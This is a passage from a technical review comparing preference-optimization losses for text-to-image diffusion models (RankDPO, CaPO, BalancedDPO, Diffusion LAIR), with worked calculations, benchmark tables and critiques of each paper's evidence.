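| $C$, $D$ | 0.171 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 2% |

The pair of $A$ and $D$ weighs about 13 times as much as the pair of $B$ and $C$. The gain accounts for a factor of 3 and the discount for a little over 4.

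The three pairs that include $A$ carry 85% of the weight, compared with half if all six pairs counted equally. At the first training step every $s_i$ is zero, so the push on an image is proportional to the total weight of the pairs it wins minus the total weight of the pairs it loses. This difference is 0.911 for $A$, 0.023 for $B$, −0.324 for $C$ and −0.610 for $D$. RankDPO therefore trains the generator to denoise $A$ better and $C$ and $D$ worse, with almost no push on $B$. With equal weights, the push on $B$ would be a third as strong as the push on $A$.

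Mistakes near the bottom of the list add little to the RankDPO loss. Suppose that after some training the four values of $s$ are −0.002, −0.001, 0.001 and 0, so that the generator has $C$ and $D$ in the wrong order. With $\beta$ at 1,000, this pair would make up 59% of an unweighted loss, compared with 13% of the RankDPO loss.

In this example the scorers split four to one on each of the six pairs, so the differences in weight come entirely from how the images did against the rest of the list. A large weight therefore doesn't mean that the scorers agreed more about that pair. Because the weight is concentrated on the top image, an error there also does more harm. The top image here is $A$, the handsome picture with a dog missing, and RankDPO would push the generator towards it harder than plain DPO would.

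Karthik and colleagues note in their appendix that with only two images in a list, the ranks are always 1 and 2. The discount is then the same constant for every pair, so the gain is the only meaningful addition to DPO. In this case the gain reflects how much the scorers agree. If all five prefer one image, the difference in gain is 1, but if they split three to two it is 0.196, so a unanimous pair gets about five times the weight. If two images in a longer list tie, their gains are equal and the pair drops out of the loss.

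### Whose ranking sets the weights

Karthik and colleagues describe two rankings of each list, one from the scorers' labels and one from the generator's current values of $s$. The overview figure shows both next to the weights, which suggests that the weights change as the generator improves. In the equations and pseudocode, however, $\tau$ comes from the labels alone. On this reading, each pair's weight stays fixed throughout training, and the generator's current ranking affects only the sigmoid, which gives a larger gradient to pairs in the wrong order.

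The figure doesn't show which reading is right. In its example, the generator ranks the four images in exactly the reverse of the right order, and according to the caption, the pair of first and fourth gets a larger penalty than the pair of second and third. This is true under both readings, because reversing a list only swaps first with fourth and second with third. The weights of the other pairs would differ. If the ranks come from the labels, the pair of $A$ and $B$ weighs seven times as much as the pair of $C$ and $D$. If they come from the generator's reversed order, $C$ and $D$ weigh four times as much as $A$ and $B$. The figure also gives the four images preference scores of 0.59, 0.95, 0.89 and 0.98, which can't be win shares because win shares in a list of four add up to 2. The figure is probably a loose sketch, and the equations and pseudocode are the better guide.

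In Liu and colleagues' version for language models, the ranks come from the model's own current scores. They cite earlier work on search which found that updating the ranks this way makes optimization smoother and gives better results than fixed ranks from the labels. RankDPO, as written, uses fixed ranks, so it loses this advantage. Fixed ranks may suit diffusion models better, though, because each $s_i$ comes from a single noise level and a single draw of noise, so a ranking based on these values would change by chance from step to step. The official code would show which version Karthik and colleagues ran, but Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, found it unavailable. They had to write their own version, which scored below their loss built on raw scores.

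### What training costs

Training SDXL with RankDPO took 400 steps with a batch size of 1,024, and ran for 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. That is 128 GPU-hours, which Karthik and colleagues round up to about 6 GPU-days. The generator went through Syn-Pic about seven times if the batch size counts lists, or fewer than two times if it counts single images.

They compare this cost with that of DPO-SDXL and three other ways of improving SDXL. MaPO is a preference loss that needs no frozen reference model, and SPO judges preferences separately at each denoising step. ELLA replaces SDXL's text encoder with a large language model, connected through a 470-million-parameter adapter.

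| Method | Training images | A100 GPU-days | DSG score | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no tuning | none | none | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| DPO-SDXL | 1.0 million | 30 | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| MaPO | 1.0 million | 25 | 74.53 | 0.80 |
| SPO | not given | 5 | 74.73 | 0.82 |
| ELLA | 34 million | 112 | 80.23 | not given |
| RankDPO | 0.24 million | 6 | 79.26 | 0.81 |

ELLA follows prompts slightly better than RankDPO, but it takes about 18 times as much training time and over 100 times as many images. It also slows down image generation, because its adapter runs at every denoising step. MaPO and SPO improve visual quality about as much as RankDPO but leave prompt-following unchanged. Karthik and colleagues report that methods that directly optimize a scorer's output take 64 to 95 GPU-days, even on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 512 pixels.

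RankDPO's 6 GPU-days exclude the 10 used to generate and label Syn-Pic. Even with those included, RankDPO used about half the computing time of DPO-SDXL, which took 30 GPU-days, not counting the work of the people who labelled its data.

### Benchmark results

Karthik and colleagues tuned both SDXL and SD3-Medium and tested them on GenEval, T2I-CompBench and DPG-Bench.

| Test | SDXL | SDXL, RankDPO | SD3-Medium | SD3-Medium, RankDPO |
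|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, mean | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, two objects | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GenEval, position | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| GenEval, colour attribution | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 58.79 | 72.33 | 81.31 | 83.26 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 46.87 | 56.93 | 59.06 | 63.45 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 52.99 | 69.67 | 75.91 | 78.72 |
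| T2I-CompBench, spatial | 21.31 | 24.53 | 34.30 | 36.49 |
| T2I-CompBench, non-spatial | 31.19 | 31.33 | 31.13 | 31.25 |
| T2I-CompBench, complex | 32.37 | 45.47 | 47.93 | 48.65 |
| DPG-Bench, DSG score | 74.65 | 79.26 | 85.54 | 86.78 |
| DPG-Bench, VQAScore | 84.33 | 87.52 | 90.58 | 90.99 |
| DPG-Bench, Q-Align | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The GenEval gains in counting and in showing two objects are the most independent evidence, because GenEval checks the images with an object detector unrelated to the five scorers. SDXL's gains of 10 to 17 points in the colour, shape and texture tests of T2I-CompBench are less independent, because that benchmark scores images with a question-answering version of BLIP, the network ImageReward is built on.

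RankDPO barely changed how well SDXL positions objects: its GenEval position score went from 0.15 to 0.14. Preference scorers are poor at telling apart captions that differ only in word order, so their labels probably carry little information about whether one object is left or right of another. SDXL and similar models also seldom get positions right, and a list with no correct image can't teach the generator much about position. The non-spatial test, which covers relations such as one person talking to another, measures the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the image and the prompt. It hardly separates the models in the comparison, whose scores range from 30.79 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 31.13 for SD3-Medium.

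SD3-Medium improved less than SDXL on most of the tests, but it started from a much higher level after its earlier round of DPO. That doesn't explain the results for visual quality, where SD3-Medium started lower than SDXL on Q-Align but gained only 0.01, compared with SDXL's 0.09. Both models trained on the same lists, including the attractive images from PixArt-Sigma and Stable Cascade, so if SDXL improved by imitating those generators, SD3-Medium should have improved similarly. Its earlier tuning may have made it harder to change, or the imitation explanation may be incomplete.

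### The user study

Karthik and colleagues also showed people pairs of images for 450 prompts from DPG-Bench and asked which they preferred overall, based on both prompt match and visual quality. SDXL tuned with RankDPO won 59.9% of comparisons with untuned SDXL and 56.0% of those with DPO-SDXL.

The margins are modest, and people still preferred the untuned generator's image about four times in ten. With one vote per prompt, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, so even the narrower win over DPO-SDXL is unlikely to be chance. The study is the only evidence in the paper that doesn't depend on a machine judge. It supports Syn-Pic and RankDPO together but not the ranking loss separately, because DPO-SDXL was trained on different images as well as with a different loss.

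### How much the ranking adds

The ablation of training objectives comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss. Karthik and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL in five ways and tested each version on DPG-Bench. Supervised fine-tuning trained only on the winning image from each pair. Weighted fine-tuning trained on all the images, with weights based on their HPSv2.1 scores. The other three methods were plain DPO, DPO weighted by the gain, and full RankDPO, which adds the rank discount.

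| Objective | DSG score | Rise in DSG score | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 74.65 | none | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.56 | 1.91 | 85.45 | 0.78 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 77.02 | 2.37 | 85.55 | 0.79 |
| DPO | 78.84 | 4.19 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| DPO with gain weights | 79.15 | 4.50 | 87.43 | 0.82 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 4.61 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

RankDPO raised the DSG score by 4.61 points. Plain DPO on the same data raised it by 4.19 points, 91% of that increase. The gain weights add 0.31 and the rank discount adds 0.11. Their combined 0.42 points is less than half of the 1.01 points that DPO gained with random labels in the labelling ablation, so it could easily be noise. On Q-Align, RankDPO and plain DPO score the same.

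Supervised fine-tuning, which never uses the losing images, gave two thirds of the improvement in Q-Align and about 40% of the improvement in the DSG score. Much of the gain in appearance therefore seems to come from training SDXL on good images from other generators. Learning from the losing images as well, as DPO does, matters more for following the prompt.

The gain weights had a larger effect on VQAScore, raising it by 1.16 points, over a third of its total improvement. This may be a real gain in prompt-following, since the weights reduce the influence of pairs with nearly equal win shares, whose labels are the least reliable. But VQAScore is also one of the five labellers, and it is more likely to agree with the other scorers on pairs with a large difference in win share, so the weights may have tuned SDXL more closely to VQAScore itself. The DSG score rose much less, which is consistent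 with both explanations.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments with language models, weights that combined the gain and the discount did better on both datasets than weights that held either one constant. Human raters picked the answers from the weighted loss as best 40% of the time on a summarization task, against 19% for DPO trained on all pairs with equal weights. On a dialogue task, the figures were 27% and 20%. Their lists held eight answers, and the advantage of the weights grew with the length of the list. A rank discount has less effect on lists of four images, and RankDPO's fixed ranks may reduce that effect further.

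A later loss for ranked images drops the weights. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best image of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. The paper reports better visual quality and preference alignment than pairwise DPO. Liu and colleagues had found no such advantage for language models. On summarization, their Plackett-Luce version beat the reference answers 88.27% of the time, compared with 88.52% for pairwise DPO. They attributed the lack of improvement to the loss using the order of the answers but not their label values.

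## CaPO: win rates in place of raw scores

Counting votes, as Karthik and colleagues did for Syn-Pic, ignores by how much one image beats another. In February 2025 Lee and colleagues, most of them at Google, published Calibrated Preference Optimization (CaPO), which keeps this information. They presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR later that year. CaPO turns each score into an estimated chance of winning, averages those chances for each image, and trains the generator to reproduce the differences between the averages.

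The dataset uses 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB. The generator being tuned makes 16 images for each prompt, so SDXL and SD3-Medium each need a separate set of 1.6 million images. Lee and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 images per prompt and chose 16 as a good trade-off between computation and results. The images for one generator would cost about $1,280 at the 0.08 cents per image that Karthik and colleagues estimated for Syn-Pic.

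MPS scores every image for general preference, VQAScore for the match with the prompt, and VILA for beauty. All the images come from the generator itself, so it can't improve by imitating a stronger model. Lee and colleagues found it difficult, for example, to make SDXL write legible text in its images, which they attribute to the limits of the base model. SD3-Medium, which starts out better at text, did improve.

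### Why raw scores don't add up

On SDXL's images for the Parti prompts, a public set of more than 1,600 test prompts, MPS averages 11.30, VQAScore 0.826 and VILA 5.953. VQAScore is a probability and can't exceed 1. VILA's scale runs from 1 to 10, and MPS has no fixed limits. Take two invented images for "two dogs beside a green bus":

| Image | MPS | VQAScore | VILA | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
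| One dog missing | 12.0 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Both dogs present | 11.4 | 0.90 | 6.0 | 18.3 |

The image with the missing dog wins because its modest lead on MPS outweighs its very large deficit on VQAScore. Weighting the scorers would correct for the difference in scale, but Lee and colleagues object that people choose such weights by rule of thumb and that the best weights may vary by prompt.

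Raw scores are also a poor training target with only one scorer, because a single score has no absolute meaning under the Bradley-Terry model. A portrait and a street scene that both score 12 may differ in quality.

### The calibrated score

CaPO replaces an image's raw score with its average probability of beating the other candidates for the same prompt:

$$R_{\mathrm{ca}}(x_i,c) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x_i,c)-r(x_j,c)\big)$$

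Here $r$ is the raw score, $N$ is the number of candidates and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry model. The following calculation uses four images that score 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Image | Raw score | Chances against the other three | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 2 | 0.731, 0.881, 0.953 | 0.855 |
| $B$ | 1 | 0.269, 0.731, 0.881 | 0.627 |
| $C$ | 0 | 0.119, 0.269, 0.731 | 0.373 |
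| $D$ | −1 | 0.047, 0.119, 0.269 | 0.145 |

Syn-Pic's vote count for one scorer would give these images 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. It would give the same values if the raw scores were 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01. In that case, CaPO's calibrated scores would be 0.505, 0.502, 0.498 and 0.495, which correctly reflects how close the raw scores are.

As the number of candidates grows, the calibrated score approaches the image's chance of beating a random image from the base model. The idea comes from identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues (2023) developed for language models. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that IPO's underlying reward is exactly this expected win rate. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues objected to DPO because maximizing a Bradley-Terry reward doesn't always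 produce a sensible model, and because without an explicit reward model DPO can regularize too little, so that the tuned model always gives the same answer.

Like Syn-Pic's win shares, the calibrated scores for one prompt always average 0.5, so the best of 16 failed images can still get a high score. This qualifies Lee and colleagues' claim on their project page that the calibrated score is a global metric, for which a higher value means better performance across different prompts.

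VILA and VQAScore weren't trained with the Bradley-Terry model. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to VILA anyway, and for VQAScore they use a ratio:

$$P(x \succ x' \mid c) = \frac{s(x,c)^\alpha}{s(x,c)^\alpha + s(x',c)^\alpha}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the VQAScore, and CaPO sets $\alpha$ to 1. The ratio is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the logarithm of the score. An image scoring 0.9 beats one scoring 0.5 with probability 0.64, but an image scoring 0.95 beats one scoring 0.85 with probability only 0.53. A one-point lead on MPS gives a win probability of 0.73.

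Calibration therefore gives all the scorers the same range but not the same spread. When a generator follows most prompts well, its VQAScores are close together, so the calibrated values cluster near 0.5 and VQAScore has little influence on the average over scorers. A larger $\alpha$ would increase that influence. At $\alpha = 4$, comparing scores of 0.95 and 0.85 would give 0.61.

### Matching the gap

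Lee and colleagues put the calibrated score in the place of the reward in DPO's original goal. The tuned generator should then differ from the base model by just enough to reproduce the calibrated scores. To compare the resulting loss with DPO and IPO, write the gap in implicit reward between winner and loser as

$$u = \beta\,[\,s(x^l) - s(x^w)\,]$$

where $s$ is again the change in denoising error, as in the diffusion DPO loss. The three losses are

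$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma(u), \qquad L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\,(1-u)^2$$

$$L_{\mathrm{CaPO}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big(R_{\mathrm{ca}}(x^w) - R_{\mathrm{ca}}(x^l) - u\big)^2$$

They differ in the value of $u$ at which the loss is lowest:

| Pair | Calibrated gap | DPO | IPO | CaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $D$ (raw scores 2 and −1) | 0.71 | no limit | 1 | 0.71 |
| $B$ and $C$ (raw scores 1 and 0) | 0.25 | no limit | 1 | 0.25 |
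| Best and worst of the four near-equal images | 0.01 | no limit | 1 | 0.01 |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training on a pair slows down but never stops. IPO sets a fixed target for the gap, while CaPO sets a target that depends on the pair. With $\beta$ at 1,000, the generator meets the target for $A$ and $D$ when the two changes in denoising error differ by 0.00071. If the difference grows beyond that, the CaPO loss rises and training pushes the difference back down. RankDPO gives no weight to pairs with nearly equal scores, whereas CaPO uses them to keep the generator from favouring either image.

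IPO's target of 1 makes more sense for human labels than for labels from a scorer. Suppose people prefer image $A$ to image $B$ with probability $p$. The target for the gap is 1 when $A$ wins and −1 when $B$ wins, so over many labels a squared loss is minimized at the average target, $2p-1$. A scorer always picks the same winner, so the target stays at 1 even when the scorer gives that winner only a 51% chance. CaPO puts the scorer's probability back into the target. With only two candidates and a raw gap of $d$, the calibrated gap is $\sigma(d) - \sigma(-d)$, which equals $2p-1$ with $p = \sigma(d)$.

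Like diffusion DPO, CaPO samples one noise level at a time. With a squared loss, the expected loss is the squared error of the average gap plus the variance of $u$ across noise levels and noise draws, so the loss also penalizes a gap that is uneven across noise levels. Wallace and colleagues added the same random noise to the winner and loser, while CaPO draws separate noise for each. Separate noise worked slightly better for CaPO, DPO and IPO.

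CaPO also weights the noise levels. It multiplies the change in denoising error by

$$w_t = \sigma(b - \lambda_t)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, high for a nearly clean image and low for a noisy one. SDXL worked best with $b = 1.5$. The weight is then 0.97 at $\lambda_t = -2$ and 0.03 at $\lambda_t = 5$, so training concentrates on the noisier images, where denoising is harder.

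### Choosing pairs from two frontiers

With one scorer, CaPO pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 images. With several scorers, there may be no single best image, so Lee and colleagues use Pareto frontiers, a standard tool for choices with several goals. One image dominates another if every scorer rates it at least as high and at least one rates it higher. The upper frontier holds the images that no other image dominates, and the lower frontier holds those that dominate no other image.

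Here are five invented images with calibrated scores from two scorers:

| Image | MPS | VQAScore | Average | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.675 | Upper |
| $B$ | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.625 | Upper |
| $C$ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.575 | Upper |
| $D$ | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.275 | Lower |
| $E$ | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.350 | Lower |

$A$ and $B$ dominate both $D$ and $E$. $C$ dominates $D$ but not $E$, because $E$ matches the prompt better. No image dominates another within $\{A, B, C\}$ or within $\{D, E\}$, so these two sets are the frontiers. Each training step randomly draws a winner from the first and a loser from the second, which gives six possible pairs. The target gap is the difference between the winner's and loser's averages, which ranges from 0.40 for $A$ and $D$ to 0.225 for $C$ and $E$. Choosing the images with the highest and lowest total calibrated scores would use only $A$ and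 $D$.

An image can also be on both frontiers, for instance if it has the highest MPS score and the lowest VQAScore in the group. Lee and colleagues remove such duplicates, apparently by dropping the image from the winners.

$C$ wins its pair with $E$ but matches the prompt less well. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) calls this a reward conflict, where DPO can make a generator worse on the dimension in which the winner is inferior. CaPO reduces the damage by setting a lower target for such pairs, but it still trains the generator to favour $C$.

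Frontiers also become less selective with more scorers. If the scorers were unrelated, about 6 or 7 of 16 images would lie on the upper frontier with three scorers, and about 12 with five. The lower frontier would contain about as many, and many images would lie on both. Real scorers agree to some extent, so the frontiers are smaller in practice, but the method is better suited to a few scorers that measure different things than to a large ensemble like Syn-Pic's.

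CaPO sets a single balance between the reward models during training. *ParetoSlider* (2026) instead gives the generator a set of reward weights along with the prompt, so a user can shift the balance after training. This method needs online training, with new images generated throughout.

### One scorer at a time

Lee and colleagues first tuned each generator on a single scorer and compared CaPO with DPO and IPO. They generated test images from the Parti prompts for SDXL and from the DPG-Bench prompts for SD3-Medium. They then used each scorer to compare every image from the tuned generator with every image from the base model for the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the tuned generator won, where 50 means no change.

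| Labels from | Loss | SDXL: MPS | SDXL: VQAScore | SDXL: VILA | SD3-M: MPS | SD3-M: VQAScore | SD3-M: VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | DPO | 58.5 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 53.2 | 54.4 |
| MPS | IPO | 56.8 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 48.3 |
| MPS | CaPO | 61.1 | 49.7 | 64.9 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 63.4 |
| VQAScore | DPO | 53.1 | 50.6 | 55.9 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| VQAScore | IPO | 53.1 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 51.1 |
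| VQAScore | CaPO | 55.5 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| VILA | DPO | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 | 53.1 | 48.7 | 70.1 |
| VILA | IPO | 53.3 | 48.5 | 76.1 | 58.3 | 50.2 | 70.8 |
| VILA | CaPO | 54.1 | 49.6 | 83.1 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 74.0 |

The clearest case of reward hacking is SDXL tuned with DPO on VILA alone. It won 81.8% of comparisons on beauty but only 46.4% on matching the prompt. VILA's scores don't depend on the prompt, so its labels can't prevent this. CaPO did slightly better on beauty and left prompt matching almost unchanged, at 49.6%, but it didn't remove the problem entirely. The supplement includes a prompt for a cat sitting on a box with a drawing of an elephant on it. After CaPO training on VILA alone, the whole picture came out in the style of a drawing.

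CaPO had the highest win rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and IPO led in the other two. Prompt matching was hard to improve with any loss. With SDXL, CaPO trained on VQAScore alone had a win rate of only 53.2% on VQAScore but 58.7% on VILA. Lee and colleagues attribute such side effects to correlation between scorers. The low spread of the VQAScore calibration may also have contributed, because it sets small targets for most pairs.

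The best checkpoint was chosen using a subset of the Parti prompts, and SDXL was also tested on Parti prompts, so its scores are probably a little high for all three losses. SD3-Medium was tested on prompts from elsewhere, and CaPO's lead there is about as large.

### Three scorers together

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scorers. Summing adds the calibrated scores and pairs the best image with the worst. Merging averages the weights of three generators, each tuned on one scorer, along a curve rather than a straight line. Frontier selection draws pairs from the two frontiers.

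| Loss | Combination | SDXL: MPS | SDXL: VQAScore | SDXL: VILA | SD3-M: MPS | SD3-M: VQAScore | SD3-M: VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Summed scores | 57.2 | 52.1 | 71.9 | 55.3 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| DPO | Merged generators | 56.5 | 52.2 | 74.3 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 63.4 |
| DPO | Frontiers | 58.1 | 52.9 | 78.6 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 68.7 |
| CaPO | Summed scores | 61.2 | 52.5 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
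| CaPO | Merged generators | 59.4 | 52.8 | 77.6 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 67.6 |
| CaPO | Frontiers | 61.2 | 54.6 | 79.2 | 59.0 | 55.7 | 69.3 |

Frontier selection matched or beat summing in every column, with most of its advantage on VILA. For SD3-Medium with CaPO, the VILA win rate rose from 57.0% to 69.3%, while the other two rose by less than two points. One reason may be that the image with the highest score from any one scorer always lies on the upper frontier, unless it is also on the lower one, so it can be chosen as the winner. In a sum, the scorer with the widest spread has the most influence on which image wins.

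Merging did nearly as well as frontier selection, and slightly better on MPS for SD3-Medium. It needs one training run per scorer, but a developer can change the balance between scorers afterwards by merging the same generators in different proportions.

Training on three scorers together worked nearly as well as training on each one alone. On SDXL, CaPO with frontiers had a 79.2% win rate on VILA, compared with 83.1% when trained only on VILA. It matched the MPS-only generator on MPS and beat the VQAScore-only generator on VQAScore, 54.6% to 53.2%.

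These experiments all use the sigmoid weighting of noise levels, for DPO and IPO as well as CaPO. In an ablation without the weighting, SDXL tuned with CaPO on the frontiers won 56.5% on MPS, 51.8% on VQAScore and 70.8% on VILA, which is lower than plain DPO with the weighting on the same kind of pairs (58.1%, 52.9% and 78.6%). For SDXL, choosing which noise levels to emphasize made more difference than replacing the DPO loss with the CaPO loss.

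### Benchmarks

GenEval and T2I-CompBench use judges other than the three scorers. These are the results for the generators tuned with CaPO:

| Test | SDXL | SDXL, CaPO | SD3-Medium | SD3-Medium, CaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GenEval, two objects | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| GenEval, position | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
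| GenEval, colour attribution | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 0.592 | 0.646 | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.546 | 0.572 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 0.608 | 0.633 | 0.712 | 0.731 |
| T2I-CompBench, spatial | 0.159 | 0.172 | 0.221 | 0.230 |

As with RankDPO, counting improved most on GenEval and the position score hardly changed. RankDPO raised SDXL's overall GenEval score by 0.06, compared with 0.04 for CaPO, but RankDPO's training images included some from SD3-Medium, which follows prompts much better than SDXL. CaPO trained only on SDXL's own images.

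Lee and colleagues also ran larger generators without tuning them. FLUX-dev, with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.66 overall on GenEval, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8 billion, scored 0.69. SD3-Medium, with 2 billion, scored 0.71 after CaPO. On T2I-CompBench, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large remained ahead of the tuned SD3-Medium on shape and texture.

### Human labels and scorer labels on the same prompts

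Karthik and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of scorer labels from that of newer images. Lee and colleagues came somewhat closer, using the 58,000 prompts of Pick-a-Pic v2. They generated 16 SDXL images per prompt, scored them with PickScore, and paired the best with the worst. They trained SDXL on these pairs with DPO and with CaPO, and compared both with SDXL tuned by DPO on the human-labelled pairs. PickScore was trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices, so both kinds of label come from the preferences of much the same group of people.

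The table shows average scores for images generated from the Parti prompts. The first row comes from the three-scorer experiment, which used the same test prompts but produced no PickScore results.

| How SDXL was tuned | PickScore | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | not given | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | 22.71 | 11.59 | 0.834 | 6.049 |
| DPO, scorer-made pairs | 22.74 | 11.59 | 0.825 | 6.074 |
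| CaPO, scorer-made pairs | 22.83 | 11.71 | 0.838 | 6.141 |

With plain DPO, human-labelled pairs and pairs ranked by PickScore gave almost the same result on the preference scorers. MPS was equal, and the PickScore gap of 0.03 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 50.7%. This near-tie is rather favourable to the human labels, since a generator trained on PickScore's rankings might be expected to score higher on PickScore.

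Human labels gave a higher VQAScore than scorer-made pairs, 0.834 against 0.825. Tuning on the scorer-made pairs left the match with the prompt about where it had been. Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts and knew what they wanted to see, so they may have been better than PickScore at catching missing or wrong details. Another possible reason is that the SDXL images for one prompt may all share the same mistake, while the human dataset contains images from several generators.

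CaPO beat DPO on all four measures when trained on the same scorer-ranked pairs. It raised VQAScore from 0.825 to 0.838, so the labels weren't the only cause of the poor match between images and prompts. Unlike CaPO, DPO gives a pair the same weight whether the two images' PickScores differ by a lot or a little.

As with Syn-Pic, both the images and the labels differ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the quality of the labels. The evaluation also relied entirely on scorers. PickScore was used for both labelling and evaluation, and MPS was trained on human comparisons similar to PickScore's.

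### What people preferred

The supplement includes a human study. Lee and colleagues drew 200 prompts at random for each comparison, and five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair of images. They told the workers to choose the better-looking image, and their examples also mentioned following the text.

| Comparison | CaPO won |
|---|---|
| SDXL with CaPO against untuned SDXL | 54.5% |
| SDXL with CaPO against SDXL with DPO on human labels | 52.0% |
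| SD3-Medium with CaPO against untuned SD3-Medium | 53.5% |

If all 1,000 votes in a comparison were independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The actual error is larger because five people voted on each pair of images, and their votes aren't independent. The advantage over untuned SDXL is probably real, but the lead over DPO on human labels could easily be due to chance.

SDXL tuned with CaPO on all three scorers won 61.2% of comparisons on MPS and 79.2% on VILA, but people preferred its images only 54.5% of the time. Part of the difference comes from how wins are counted, since a scorer gives a full win for a lead of 0.1, where people would split almost evenly. But the average MPS score rose by 0.36, which by the Bradley-Terry formula would mean a preference of about 59%, or a little less after allowing for variation between images. Gains like these on automatic scorers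 therefore overstate what people notice, most of all on VILA, the aesthetic scorer.

### BalancedDPO: a majority vote on existing pairs

A month after the CaPO preprint, Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *BalancedDPO*, proposed a simpler answer to incompatible scales. They kept the image pairs from Pick-a-Pic and discarded the human labels. Four scorers vote on each pair: HPS, PickScore, a CLIP score for the match with the text, and an aesthetic predictor. The image with more votes becomes the winner, and training uses the ordinary DPO loss. Every 100 steps, they replace the frozen copy in that loss with the current generator.

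They tested other ways of combining the four scores by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measuring how often it beat the untuned version on each scorer:

| How the winner was chosen | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 69.70 | 31.65 | 53.54 | 53.54 |
| Sum of normalized scores | 84.28 | 42.54 | 60.29 | 62.23 |
| One scorer, drawn at random each step | 83.83 | 56.22 | 49.15 | 38.04 |
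| Majority vote | 85.19 | 78.45 | 64.31 | 69.36 |

Summing raw scores made the generator clearly worse on the CLIP score, at 31.65%, which supports the argument against adding scores on different scales. Normalizing the scores helped, but less than voting did.

The majority vote produced large gains only when Tamboli and colleagues combined it with the moving reference model. In a separate ablation with the reference held fixed, the vote's win rates were 62.96% on HPS and 47.14% on PickScore, lower than the 70.71% and 56.23% they measured for DPO on human labels. A moving reference also loosens the penalty for drifting from the original model, and that penalty is DPO's main safeguard against reward hacking.

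Four votes can still cancel out when scorers disagree, although Tamboli and colleagues argue that voting avoids this problem. If the scorers split two to two, the votes sum to zero and, by their formula, the pair contributes no gradient. An odd number of scorers would avoid this. In such a split, CaPO's averaged calibrated scores would usually still favour one image by a small margin.

The evaluation uses the same four scorers that ranked the training pairs, with no human judges. One result is hard to explain. Training a generator on PickScore's labels alone made it worse on PickScore, where it won only 43.77% of comparisons against the untuned model.

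## Diffusion LAIR: human-collected images rescored by PickScore

Tamboli and colleagues relabelled the pairs in Pick-a-Pic with machine votes but kept each pair together. In May 2026 Wang and colleagues introduced Diffusion LAIR (listwise advantage-weighted implicit reward), which instead pools all the Pick-a-Pic v2 images for a prompt, scores each one with PickScore and trains the generator on the scored list. It needs no new images or human labels. At the speed Karthik and colleagues report for their scorers, one GPU could score the whole dataset in about a day.

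### From single clicks to scored lists

Wang and colleagues count about 59,000 different prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2, so an average prompt has about 17 images and 16 human choices. The last two numbers are close because the web app replaced only the rejected image after each choice, so every further choice added one new image.

Most losing images therefore lost once and were not shown again. For example, the four images for "a red bicycle against a yellow wall" scored 22.5 ($A$), 21.9 ($C$), 21.3 ($B$) and 20.4 ($D$). If a user saw $A$ first and preferred it to each of the others in turn, the dataset would hold three pairs, all won by $A$. Ordinary DPO would start by pushing the generator away from $C$ as hard as from $D$, although $C$ is nearly as good as $A$. PickScore places all four images on one scale. In a list of 17 images, it orders all 136 possible pairs, of which people judged about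 16.

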